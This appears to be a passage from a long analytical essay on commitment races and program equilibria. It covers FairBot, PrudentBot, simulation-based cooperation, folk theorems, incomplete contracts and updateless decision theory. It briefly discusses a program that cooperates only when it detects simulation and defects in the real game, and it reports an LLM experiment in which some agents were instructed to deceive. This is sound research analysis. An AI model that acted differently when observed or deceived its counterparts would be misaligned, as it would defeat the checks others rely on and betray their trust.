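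Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B has a proof, A is true. Likewise, if A has a proof, B is true. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each, so if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. The formal system can prove this implication from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove "A and B". Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

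FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects only if it fails to find one. This difference rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, even though that outcome might seem just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

FairBot needs to read and reason about its opponent's source code, but the opponent doesn't have to be a copy. Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms. The version I have described is not strictly a program, because no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch showed that a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, such as a million characters, still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low, it can miss the proof and defect even against a program that always cooperates.

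The approach therefore fails when a proof exists but is too long to find, or when the opponent's behaviour is too complicated for the axioms to settle. Barasz and colleagues constructed a series of conditional cooperators, each harder to reason about in this way than the last. Any program of FairBot's general type that defects against unconditional defectors will not cooperate with any member beyond some point in the series.

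FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw. They compared an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, which people don't feel obliged to repay by infecting their friends.

Barasz and colleagues therefore proposed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The second proof has to assume that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, because arithmetic can't prove that FairBot's search for a proof will fail. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the unconditional cooperator. Some test of this sort is unavoidable, because they proved that a program of this type that considers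 only how its opponent treats it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with the unconditional cooperator. An agent therefore has to know how its opponent would have treated someone else to tell whether the opponent's commitment is conditional.

### Running the other program

Proofs about an opponent's program are hard to find. Running the program and copying what it does would be easier, but if both programs try this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever produces an answer.

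Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem of programs simulating each other forever by adding a small random chance of stopping. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. Each program further up the chain copies that cooperation, so both programs always cooperate. The chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

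To see why it doesn't pay to exploit this program, note that in the table above a player who cooperates with probability c, against an opponent who cooperates with probability x, gets 1 + 3x − c on average. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)c, so the player facing it gets

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

This expected payoff rises with c as long as ε is below 2/3, so the best response is to cooperate every time. With ε at 0.01, a player who always defects gets 1.03 and one who always cooperates gets 3.

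The program needs to be able to run its opponent, but it doesn't have to understand the opponent's text, and it responds identically to programs that behave alike. It also relies on the opponent behaving the same in a simulation as in the real game. An opponent that could tell when it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation, then defect in the real game and get a payoff of 4.

The construction becomes impractical if the simulations take too long, as the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes. It can also fail with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that with three players, each simulation has two other programs to run, so it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, that is more than one, and the simulations can multiply forever. At ε =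 0.01, they almost always do. The program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as FairBot does.

### Programs that do not match

The three constructions would be of limited use if each worked only when both players picked the same one. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld examined what happens when they pick different ones. The text-comparing program defects against the others, and they defect against it, except that the simulating program has a small chance of cooperating outright. But FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program can all cooperate with one another.

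FairBot and the simulating program cooperate for much the same reason as two FairBots do. FairBot will cooperate if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, and if FairBot cooperates, the simulating program will copy it. So a proof that the simulating program cooperates would make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem that proof exists.

PrudentBot's condition is harder to satisfy. The simulating program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, so it sometimes cooperates even with an unconditional defector. Oesterheld therefore gave PrudentBot a threshold θ and required it to prove that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate only if θ is no higher than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01 and θ is 0.99, each gets 3. If θ is 0.995, PrudentBot defects and the simulating program cooperates one time in a hundred,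 so PrudentBot gets 1.03 and the simulating program gets 0.99. Both players wanted to cooperate with anyone who would do the same, but they failed because their standards differed by half a percentage point. Kokotajlo's two agents went to war for a similar reason, because their definitions of bullying differed slightly.

Still, the result is encouraging for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because people who had never coordinated could choose quite different methods and each get 3. But the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case because conditional cooperators have an obvious outcome to aim for. Barasz and colleagues noted that in other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem and no guidance on how to solve it.

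No program can win cooperation from every opponent, because for any program someone could write another that cooperates with everybody except that one. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with an unconditional defector. TrollBot therefore defects against FairBot, which is safe because it doesn't cooperate with such defectors. The researchers thought programs like TrollBot were unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory sense in which any program that relies on such proofs was the best.

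A conditional cooperator can also face an agent that has already committed unconditionally. For example, the simulating program can play Chicken, with "swerve" in place of "cooperate" and ε set to 0.01. Two copies of the program both swerve and get 0 each. Against a driver already committed to daring, the program swerves 1% of the time and otherwise crashes, for an average payoff of −9.91. The program gives other drivers a strong reason not to commit to daring, but that doesn't help against a driver who committed before learning about the program.

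### How many outcomes can be stable

Kalai and colleagues asked which outcomes conditional commitments could make stable. Their answer is the commitment folk theorem, named for its resemblance to the "folk theorem" for repeated games. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some lottery over the game's outcomes would produce it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could secure when the other player was trying to minimize their payoff. For any finite two-player game, there is a set of conditional commitments that makes every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs an equilibrium. Participation is voluntary, because each player can always choose an ordinary action without making a conditional commitment.

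The proof uses a fairly simple device. Each player submits a target lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same target, the device adds their numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the lottery. If one player picks a number at random, the fractional part is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever number the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the targets differ, both players play their fallback actions, which each has chosen to keep the other's payoff as low as possible. Anyone who departs from the agreed target therefore gets no more than they could have secured against a hostile opponent.

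The shared lottery makes a large difference in some games. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, each of two players can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both relinquish, both get 0. Fighting is always better for the individual, so without commitments each gets 2. A fair lottery over who relinquishes gives each player 5 on average. If the players could only randomise separately, their best equal result would be 3.125 each on average, with each fighting with probability 5/8. Kalai and colleagues found that Tennenholtz's own folk theorem, in which the programs randomise separately, reaches no more than this figure in a close variant of the game.

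Conditional commitments can support cooperation in one-off games of every kind, but they can also support many other outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1. In one equilibrium, both cooperate and get 3 each. In another, player 1 always cooperates while player 2 cooperates only two-thirds of the time, so player 1 averages 2 and player 2 averages 3.33. Player 1 accepts this because refusing would reduce the payoff to 1. A mirror-image equilibrium favours player 1, and there are infinitely many others in between.

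In Chicken, a driver can guarantee no more than −1 against a determined opponent. The outcome where both swerve is therefore an equilibrium of the commitment game, although it was not one in the original game. The outcomes where one driver gives way to the other are also equilibria. In the bargaining problem, (5, 5) and (6.67, 3.33) are both feasible and better for both players than fighting, so both are stable by the same reasoning. Players 1 and 2 were fighting about which of these to choose, and the theorem does not determine which one they will choose. The question of which stable outcome players will settle on is called the problem of equilibrium selection.

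The theorem may even give the players something new to race for. If player 2 is the first to commit to the device that names the lopsided target in the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's best response is to name it too and take 2. Player 1 would have liked to be first with the mirror image. If each commits to their own favourite before seeing the other's, the targets differ and both get 1. The commitments are now conditional on each other, but it still pays to be first, and it is still costly when both try. (The incompatible demands that the Center on Long-Term Risk warns of could arise in the same way, if two AI systems each locked a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either could verify what the other had done.)

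Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that so many equilibria would require a lot of coordination. They imagined a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with an endless supply of contracts, each of which takes effect only if both sign it. If the two can't talk, it is hard to see how they would pick the same one. If they can talk, even without binding themselves, they will probably agree on one, as people usually do. A contract can also help settle a dispute over who gets the better deal. Suppose two parents must decide who has custody of a child. They could sign a contract under which each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and one parent gets custody if the numbers match and the other if they don't. Either parent can guarantee an even chance of custody by choosing a number at random.

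This solution is reasonable for people who want a deal and have time to talk before signing anything. It helps less in a commitment race, and the two sides might also disagree about whether an even chance is fair.

### Conditions on what to reveal

The folk theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. Françoise Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extended it to players with private information. But those players could not prove what they knew, so they could reach only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying, which excludes many of the best ones. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton removed this restriction by letting players make verifiable disclosures and choose who receives them, depending on the others' commitments.

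They illustrate the difficulty with a war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong, and if country 2 rejects the offer, they fight. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.8 if it is strong. A weak country 2 will accept 0.3, but a strong one will accept no less than 0.7. If country 1 thinks country 2 has a one-in-five chance of being strong, offering 0.3 is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 to country 1, while offering 0.7 is worth only 0.3. Country 1 will therefore offer 0.3, and whenever country 2 is strong they will fight, which reduces their combined payoff by 0.2.

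A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two places is the weak point in its defences. Country 1 won't risk a surprise attack while it has to guess the location, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If it knew the location, it would attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

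With a conditional disclosure, country 2 can commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to exploit the weak point and to offer, say, 0.75 if the army proves to be strong. In that case, country 1 would keep 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it would get from fighting, and country 2 would get 0.75 instead of 0.7. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that commitments of this kind can make any feasible outcome an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player, whatever their private information, at least what they could secure while the others punished them. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. If a player departs from the agreed commitment, the others share what they know with each other but not with that player, and use it to punish them.

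In this first version, the devices recognise only the exact devices they were designed to work with, as Tennenholtz's program does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that follows Oesterheld's method. With a small probability, it reveals its information and plays its part unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other programs and does the same if they do. To stop the simulations from multiplying when there are many players, all the programs take their random draws from a common source, so that the simulations end together. The source doesn't reveal how deep a program is in the chain of simulations, because a program with that information could be written to behave well only when another program was simulating it.

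Because the program has a small chance of cooperating outright, others can exploit it slightly. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, a player could gain at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by departing from it, where u is the highest payoff available in the game. When ε is 0.01, that is about 2 per cent of u.

This would be difficult to put into practice, partly because showing another agent one's source code may reveal the information the commitment was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies could inspect each other and report only what the commitments allowed. The contents would be deleted if any copy tried to send out more. The two acknowledge that no present institution or AI system is transparent enough for this, and that developers who do not coordinate might build systems that cannot read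 each other's commitments. Even agents that could read them would have to agree on which outcome to aim for.

The Center on Long-Term Risk stresses that in some of these schemes, an agent has to verify more than what the other's commitment will do in the case at hand. It has to verify precisely how that commitment would have responded to different commitments. PrudentBot does this with proofs about short programs. It is unclear whether anyone could do it for a large neural network.

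### Language models as players

Few experiments have tested any of this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ran one in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, with large language models writing the programs. They first checked whether such models could read a strategy. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments removed and the programs' names disguised, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Several smaller models did worse than chance when they answered immediately, but most improved greatly when they reasoned step by step.

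These scores show that a model can often recognise a conditional cooperator without a matching text. But a 16 per cent error rate would be high for an irrevocable commitment. The test also asked about only one very simple opponent, whereas a conditional commitment may depend on how a program would respond to many others.

In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and then played ten rounds. The agents then saw the code and the results and wrote new programs. Each run lasted ten of these cycles, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did ten runs for each pairing of three kinds of agent. They told the first kind only to maximise its payoff, the second to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the third to use deception where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma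 and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense.

All three kinds did best when paired with the cooperative agents, which lost a little to the other two. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler, and the agents mostly stopped reading code and used variants of tit for tat instead.

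Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. The problem of equilibrium selection therefore remained even though the agents could read each other's code.

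The cooperation in this experiment is not strong evidence for mutually conditional commitments. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward or punish its opponent for earlier moves without reading its code. The three constructions were designed for one-off games, which do not allow this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that the models' training data probably included tit for tat. They mention an earlier study by Adrian Hutter in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to settle on cooperation.

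## The problem of choosing the exceptions in advance

Kokotajlo replied to the argument from information that a conditional commitment is still a commitment. An agent that wants to say "I will do A unless..." has to decide which exceptions to include, and when to stop thinking and bind itself. He gave three reasons, not equally strong, to expect it to choose badly. First, working out good exceptions takes time, and the race leaves little. Second, some of the right exceptions may not occur to the agent for a very long time. Third, while looking for them, the agent may discover an opponent who will threaten it whatever it commits to, and may give in by making an exception for that opponent.

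### How many cases there are

Suppose Alice describes each encounter on the road by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there is ice, whether the other driver's steering has rusted and whether anyone is watching. Ten features give 2^10, or 1,024, cases. She can dare or swerve in each, so there are 2^1024 possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Each additional feature doubles the number of cases and squares the number of policies. If she spent one second on each case, ten features would take 17 minutes, twenty would take 12 days and thirty would take 34 years.

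These figures overstate the work, because Alice can use an exception clause instead of going through the cases one by one. "Dare unless the road is icy" settles all 1,024 of them with a single condition. If each feature either is or isn't enough reason to swerve by itself, she has only ten decisions to make. She has more to decide when features matter in combination, since ten features make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Rusted steering, for example, might justify an exception only if Alice can inspect it.

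Whether Alice has time to work out the exceptions depends on how quickly the others act. Suppose that any of ten hazards can stop the other driver from swerving. Each is present in 1 per cent of encounters, never two at once, and Alice needs an hour to work out an exception for each. Always daring is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, and daring with all ten exceptions is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If nobody else were in a hurry, she should take the ten hours.

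Suppose that in any hour there is a 10 per cent chance that the other driver will commit to daring first, leaving her with −1. If she works for an hour and finds one exception, she can expect 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.109. That is slightly worse than committing at once, and each further hour makes it worse, so she commits with no exceptions. If she could find all ten exceptions in an hour, she could expect 0.62, but that helps her only if the other driver doesn't speed up as well. Cleverer agents would write better exceptions in the same time, but they might have less time before someone else commits.

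An opponent can deliberately shorten the time available to choose exceptions. If a car dealer offers a price only to customers who accept on the spot, they can use only the exceptions they worked out before they came in. Similarly, if an opponent predicts what Alice will do by simulating her first hour of thought, an exception she thinks of in the second hour can't affect the prediction.

### What contract writers do about the cost

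Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) started from the observation that thinking about contingencies is costly, so people rely on rules of thumb and leave their contracts incomplete. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) derived incompleteness from the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour. They distinguished rigidity, where the parties' obligations depend too little on circumstances, from discretion, where the contract doesn't specify behaviour in enough detail.

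Battigalli and Maggi later described the language of such contracts in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (2008). It consists of simple sentences that are either true or false, such as "the passenger's bag is red", and the cost of a contract is proportional to its amount of detail. In their example, an airport wants a guard to check the passport of every passenger with a moustache and search every red bag. Ten such features would make 1,024 types of passenger, but ten clauses would cover them all, because each of the guard's actions depends on only one feature. Alice, by contrast, has a single action that may depend on all ten features.

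The effort of working out exceptions can make it sensible to leave some out. If Alice's 1,024 cases are equally likely, an exception that prevents a crash in one of them raises her expected payoff by 9/1,024, or just under 0.009. If working it out lowers her payoff by 0.01, she should accept the occasional crash. So an agent with a short list of exceptions has not necessarily chosen badly. The harm comes from leaving out exceptions that would have been worth the effort if nobody had been racing to commit.

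People who write contracts can also put off some of the work until they see what happens. In Battigalli and Maggi's 2008 model of this choice, even very small writing costs determine whether each task is best handled by a conditional clause written once, a series of contracts written as circumstances arise, or a fixed clause that the parties later replace with a conditional one. Conditional clauses do better when circumstances are cheap to describe, when the environment is more uncertain, and when the relationship will last longer. Battigalli and Maggi cite a study of natural gas contracts in the United States, many of which gained conditional clauses over the years.

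An agent that binds itself alone also has to spend effort describing cases, but waiting is much less useful to it. If Alice leaves a case open until it arises, her opponent can expect her to choose her best response then, so she has no commitment in that case. A buyer and a seller can safely add a clause to their contract next year because both have to agree to it, but if Alice could add clauses by herself, she could revoke her commitment.

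*Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, an article from the American think tank AEI, describes a related distinction that Corrao, Flynn and Sastry draw between front-end and back-end costs. The parties incur front-end costs in advance for every hypothetical case, and back-end costs only for what actually happens. An agent that lists its exceptions before committing incurs front-end costs, at the point in the race when it can least spare the time.

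Another way to save time is to settle who will decide a question and leave the answer for later. *Satisficing Contracts*, by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, models two parties who need time to deliberate. The parties may leave some future transactions open and give one of them the right to decide those transactions, which makes that party less inclined to drag out the initial negotiation. Alice could give this right only to her later self, whom her opponents can pressure, or to an outsider, whom she would have to trust.

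Even a case that is easy to foresee and describe may be better left out. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) argued that mentioning a case gives the parties less to argue about if that case occurs, but also gives them a reference point that can make negotiation harder in every other case. For example, if player 1 writes that it will accept 5 from anyone already committed to the Nash solution, everyone else may ask why they should settle for less.

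### When unforeseen cases do no harm

An agent with plenty of time may still omit an exception because the possibility has never occurred to it. For example, Player 1 could not have made an exception for believers in the Nash solution if it had never heard of the Nash solution.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that gaps of this sort need not harm a contract, because the parties care only about payoffs. Suppose a buyer will need some good next year, but neither she nor the seller knows what it will be. They know only that the right good will be worth a certain sum to her and any other will be worth nothing. They can agree now that the seller will name a good next year, and that she will either accept it and pay that sum or reject it and pay nothing. The seller then has an incentive to name the right good, even if nobody can describe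 it today. An upfront payment can divide the gain between them however they like.

In more complicated cases, a party may be tempted to lie about what has happened. In Maskin and Tirole's solution, party 1 announces which actions are available and what each is worth to both parties, and party 2 accepts or challenges the announcement. Suppose party 1 claims that an action is worth 7 to him when it is really worth 10. Party 2 can offer him a choice between the action and a payment of 8. He would take the payment if the action were worth only 7, so choosing the action exposes the lie. Party 1 pays a large penalty whenever he is challenged, and party 2 also pays one if the challenge fails, so party 1 tells the truth and party 2 has no reason to challenge. Since both can foresee how this procedure would end, party 1 can instead propose a single action, and party 2 will accept it.

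This result depends on the parties being able to assign probabilities to their future payoffs, even if they can't describe the events that will produce them. Both must learn what has happened, and a court must be able to check which actions are possible. They must also be able to rule out renegotiation or, in the kind of model economists usually study, be at least slightly averse to risk. Finally, the best contract must not have to distinguish between situations that differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's payoffs.

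Maskin and Tirole criticised economic models in which people could not describe the future but could calculate exactly what it would be worth to them. They accepted that the costs of foreseeing and describing events matter in reality. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) answered their criticism with a model intended to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

Part of the argument also applies to an agent acting alone. Alice can commit to daring "unless daring would cause a crash", which covers rust and hazards she has never imagined. The clause protects her against accidents, but it also means she will swerve whenever a predictor dares, so the predictor will dare.

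In one of Maskin and Tirole's own counterexamples, a worker makes a widget that comes out blue if he works hard and red if he shirks. The buyer doesn't care about the colour, but a contract that specifies it can tie the worker's pay directly to his effort. If nobody foresaw the colours, the parties can't recover this information later by asking what the widget is worth. They have to base his pay on its quality, which depends partly on luck, so he bears a risk that a contract based on colour would have spared him.

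Rusted steering and steering that the other driver has jammed on purpose are like the two colours. In both cases the other driver can't turn, and Alice gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring. She wants to give way to rust but not to sabotage, which giving way would encourage. A clause that refers only to payoffs treats the two alike. To resist threats, she needs a condition about how the situation arose, and she may not have thought of every way an opponent could cause it.

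Maskin and Tirole also assume that the parties can foresee their payoffs, which Alice can't always do. Before she considered that a predictor might be crazy, she knew how bad a crash would be but saw no chance of one. Their parties also sign a contract together, which gives each a reason to expose the other's lies. Drivers in a commitment race have no such contract, so if Alice wrongly concludes that her exception applies and swerves, the other driver gains from her mistake and won't correct it.

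Kokotajlo's point about possibilities the agent hasn't thought of therefore applies most strongly to unfamiliar opponents and tactics. A general clause about payoffs can cover many unforeseen accidents, but an opponent can exploit it.

### The risk of looking for exceptions

To decide which opponents deserve an exception, Alice has to think about what they might do. She may realise that some drivers will dare no matter what she commits to. Swerving for such a driver gets her −1 instead of −10, so an exception looks worthwhile.

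But if only one driver in ten is like this and she can't tell them from the predictors, the exception lowers her average payoff from −0.1 to −1, even though it helps her in the case she is thinking about. The "cowards" in Kokotajlo's argument would make the exception anyway, because they respond to each threat they learn of as if nothing else depended on their response.

This danger arises only if the agent thinks about other agents while it is still free to choose, and if they can foresee what it will conclude. Learning about ice, for example, gives no one power over Alice. Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could use this difference by continuing to learn about the world and about bargaining in general, but committing early to put off detailed thought about what hostile agents might do. That could work well if most agents did it before they knew much about one another. However, an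 agent that avoids thinking about its future opponents may also miss that some of them have a different idea of fairness, which is what player 1 needed to know.

### If the agent knew which situations it would face

The agent that needed a digit of pi for a quiz show, but not for Counterfactual Mugging, could get the benefits of both learning and commitment because it knew exactly which situations it would face. The Counterfactual Mugging bet is worth $450 on average if the agent ignores the digit and nothing if it acts on it. Suppose the quiz pays $500 for correctly saying whether the digit is even. Ignoring the digit in both situations is worth $450 + $250 = $700, since a guess in the quiz is right half the time. Using it in both is worth $500. Using it in the quiz and ignoring it in the bet is worth $950.

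The agent can write this commitment as "ignore the digit except in the quiz" or "use the digit except in the bet." Both rules are worth $950 if those are the only two situations. But in a third situation, an agent with the first rule will ignore the digit and an agent with the second will use it. If the new situation is an engineering problem that depends on the digit, the first agent will get it wrong. If it is the same bet with a hundred times the stakes, the second agent will give up $45,000 on average. The main action in a conditional commitment also applies to every situation the agent didn't foresee, so the agent has to choose a default without knowing what it will apply to.

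A complete list of future situations would make the default irrelevant, but agents can rarely write one because they may not know what there is to learn. Such a list is easiest to write for narrow, familiar tasks, where exceptions are less necessary.

### Whether decision theory has to solve this anyway

The reader who had recommended conditional commitments replied that humans and badly built AI systems might make the mistake of giving in to an agent that threatens regardless, but that no agent that reliably "one-boxes" would. The term comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor lets an agent take either a closed box alone (one-boxing) or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

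Kokotajlo objected that an agent following evidential decision theory would one-box but still give in to an opponent's commitment. Such an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only the closed box is good news because it suggests that the million is there. But if both boxes are transparent, an agent that sees the million already knows it is there, so it takes both boxes. (A predictor who foresees this leaves the million out.) An opponent's visible commitment is like the transparent box. Once Alice has seen it, she swerves, because that is the best news still available.

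The reader conceded this and claimed only that updateless decision theory has to deal with such opponents anyway, so allowing exceptions doesn't make the task harder.

An agent that may make exceptions can still choose a policy of "no exceptions", so its best policy is at least as good as it would be without that freedom, as long as opponents respond to the policy it adopts and not to the options it had. An updateless Alice would also avoid judging an exception in isolation, but she would still give in to threats if her early beliefs made them likely enough. Her decision theory identifies the best policy given those beliefs, but it doesn't provide the beliefs or determine how long she should spend improving them before she binds herself.

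Some defenders of the theory add that an updateless agent doesn't need a list. When a situation arises, it can ask what it would have committed to if it had thought of that situation earlier, and then do that. It would consider one case when it came up, instead of 1,024 in advance. It would also keep the advantage of early commitment against any opponent who could foresee its answer, though opponents may find it hard to foresee an answer the agent hasn't worked out yet.

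Kokotajlo replied that it is unclear what the agent should imagine its earlier self knew. Suppose Alice meets a driver who is about to dare. If she imagines an earlier self who knew that this driver would dare regardless, that self would have committed to swerving, and Alice is a coward again. If she imagines one who knew nothing of such drivers, that self would have committed to daring, and she will crash. She wants something in between, such as an earlier self with her present intelligence and general experience but no knowledge of this encounter. But her general experience may include knowing that such threats are common, and it isn't obvious which parts of that experience to leave out. Kokotajlo knew of several attempts to specify what the earlier self should know and thought none had worked.

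The rejoinder therefore replaces the difficulty of choosing exceptions with the difficulty of choosing the beliefs from which to derive them, which the agent still has to do early. It also weakens the case for conditional commitments, which were supposed to let an agent bind itself before it had become wise. If the agent needs a sound decision theory and sensible beliefs about its opponents to choose its exceptions well, it has to be fairly wise already. Kokotajlo claimed only that the problem persists in much the same form, and the rejoinder is consistent with that claim.

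Some people who have worked on updateless decision theory for years doubt that the problem has a good solution even in principle. Others expect sufficiently capable agents to find one, but each agent would have to do so before the race pushed it into committing.

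## What it costs to make exceptions for committed agents

Suppose Alice realises in time that she should make an exception and swerve for a driver who has already committed to daring, because she would lose 10 by crashing and only 1 by swerving. She still has to decide whether to grant the exception, since anyone who knows about it can qualify by committing to daring.

### Exceptions in Chicken

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Alice has the payoffs in the Chicken table, and the other drivers can foresee her policy. A share q of them are already-committed agents, who bound themselves to dare before anyone had an exception clause and without regard to whether anyone would. The rest are responsive agents, who choose their commitments based on what they predict others will do.

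As in the earlier example of the crazy predictor, always daring gives Alice an average payoff of 1 − 11q. "Dare unless the other driver is committed to daring" gives her −1, because every responsive driver then commits to daring. The exception therefore raises her average payoff only if q is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. When q is 10 per cent, the exception gains her 0.9 on average by preventing crashes but loses her 1.8 because responsive drivers no longer give way.

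Alice could narrow the exception to commitments that nobody adopted because of it. If she can always identify those, a responsive driver gains nothing by committing. She then gets 1 from each responsive driver and −1 from each already-committed one, for an average of 1 − 2q. That is better than always daring if any drivers are already committed.

A real test would make mistakes. Suppose a responsive driver who commits has a probability e of wrongly passing it. Passing is worth 1 and failing leads to a crash, worth −10, so committing is worth e − 10(1 − e), or 11e − 10. Swerving is worth −1, so committing is better only if e is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Even a rough test can therefore deter responsive drivers from committing. If they can fool it half the time, committing is worth −4.5.

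How accurate Alice's test must be depends on how much the other driver would lose in a crash. If that loss is c instead of 10, the threshold for e is (c − 1)/(c + 1). When c is 2, the threshold is only one third, so Alice needs a much more accurate test against opponents who would lose little.

She may also reject drivers who really were already committed. If this happens with probability f, she earns 1 − 2q − 9qf, because each wrongful rejection turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 10. With q at 10 per cent and f at 20 per cent, she earns 0.62. If she rejects everyone, f is 1 and she is back to 1 − 11q.

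As long as e is below 9/11, no responsive driver tries to fool Alice, so being easy to fool does her no harm, whereas every wrongful rejection causes a crash. She should therefore give drivers the benefit of the doubt, but only while e stays below that threshold. If e rises to 0.9, the responsive drivers all commit, and she swerves for nine in ten of them and crashes into the tenth. With q at 10 per cent and no wrongful rejections, her average payoff drops from 0.8 to −1.81. Since she is unlikely to know e exactly, she would be wise to keep it well below 9/11.

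### Finding out why someone committed

Some origins are easy to establish. For example, an inspector can usually tell rust from sabotage by the physical evidence. The date of a deliberate commitment is less reliable evidence of its origin, because a driver who predicts Alice's exception can commit before she has written it. Alice needs to know whether the driver would still have committed if she had been certain to make no exception.

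No record can directly show what an agent would have done in other circumstances. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes the same difficulty in a scheme for AI systems with incompatible demands to settle on a compromise. One system would have to show that the availability of a compromise had not led it to demand more. DiGiovanni thinks this could be harder to verify than other commitments, because the other side must establish how the system would have behaved with different beliefs, after a period in which many things may have influenced it.

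If Alice can read the driver's program, she might run it on the false premise that she makes no exceptions for committed agents, and see whether it still commits. But the program may no longer contain the reasoning that led to the commitment. A sophisticated agent could replace itself with a single instruction to dare, and that instruction would look the same whatever the agent's motive had been.

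*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), calls such an agent a rock with an ultimatum. The post originally argued that commitment races are manageable because intelligent agents can take their time to choose a reasonable commitment, as long as they don't look at anyone else's first. A later correction describes a possible flaw. An agent might sensibly make an exception for rocks that became rocks before realising the exception would exist. Nobody could become a rock in order to exploit it, so the exception would seem harmless. But becoming a rock would then be a winning strategy for any agent that didn't know the strategy would win, and the race might start again.

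For instance, a driver might have a hunch that thoughtful people give way to stubborn ones, and commit to daring before thinking about Alice. He qualifies for her exception because he hasn't realised that she will make one. Yet he benefits from behaviour that her test was supposed to stop rewarding. A driver who suspected that the test worked this way would have a reason to commit quickly, because thinking for longer could disqualify him.

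One answer is that such victories are flukes. DiGiovanni quotes the writer Udell, who argued that a bot could beat Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the idea of commitment races, only "by accident", because it would have to bind itself before it understood why that was valuable. DiGiovanni gives this as an example of people being too sure that they can determine how others will respond. It is also unclear how reassuring it is to call these wins accidents, since if many agents commit on crude hunches, Alice will still meet many of them.

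A commenter on the 2025 post argued instead that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock can no longer change. On this view, if most rocks were former unfair bargainers who had hidden their origins, other agents would come to suspect every rock and refuse them all, so the disguise would stop working.

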